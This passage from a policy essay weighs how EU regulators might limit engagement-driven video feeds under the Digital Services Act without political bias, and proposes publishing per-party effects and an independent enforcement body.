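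This reply is persuasive for some remedies and weak for others. A rule against using viewing time applies to every video, whatever opinion it expresses. But a platform can make a post almost invisible without removing it. The Commission also had to decide that repeated videos about body image were harmful before it could object to them, a decision that medical evidence can guide. If officials decided that repeated videos about immigration harmed civic discourse, they would have far less evidence to guide them, and the parties that campaign most on immigration would lose the most reach.

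Even a rule that ignores opinions can affect parties unequally, for example if one party's videos hold attention for longer. That does not make the rule censorship, but the Commission should ask platforms to measure the effect on each party and publish the results. It could also limit political remedies to matters such as the signals a feed uses, the controls it offers and the data researchers can access, and let users and voters decide which opinions are acceptable.

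Platform owners can already change what millions of people see, and some have, so leaving platforms alone would not keep politics out of the feed. Government pressure does not always aim to restrict speech, either. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back DSA enforcement, and it would also be political interference if the Commission dropped a well-founded case to avoid tariffs. An enforcement body independent of both the Commission and national governments would answer the objection about political interference better than assurances from officials. It would also have to publish enough of its test methods, at least after a case closed, for critics to check that it treated parties alike.
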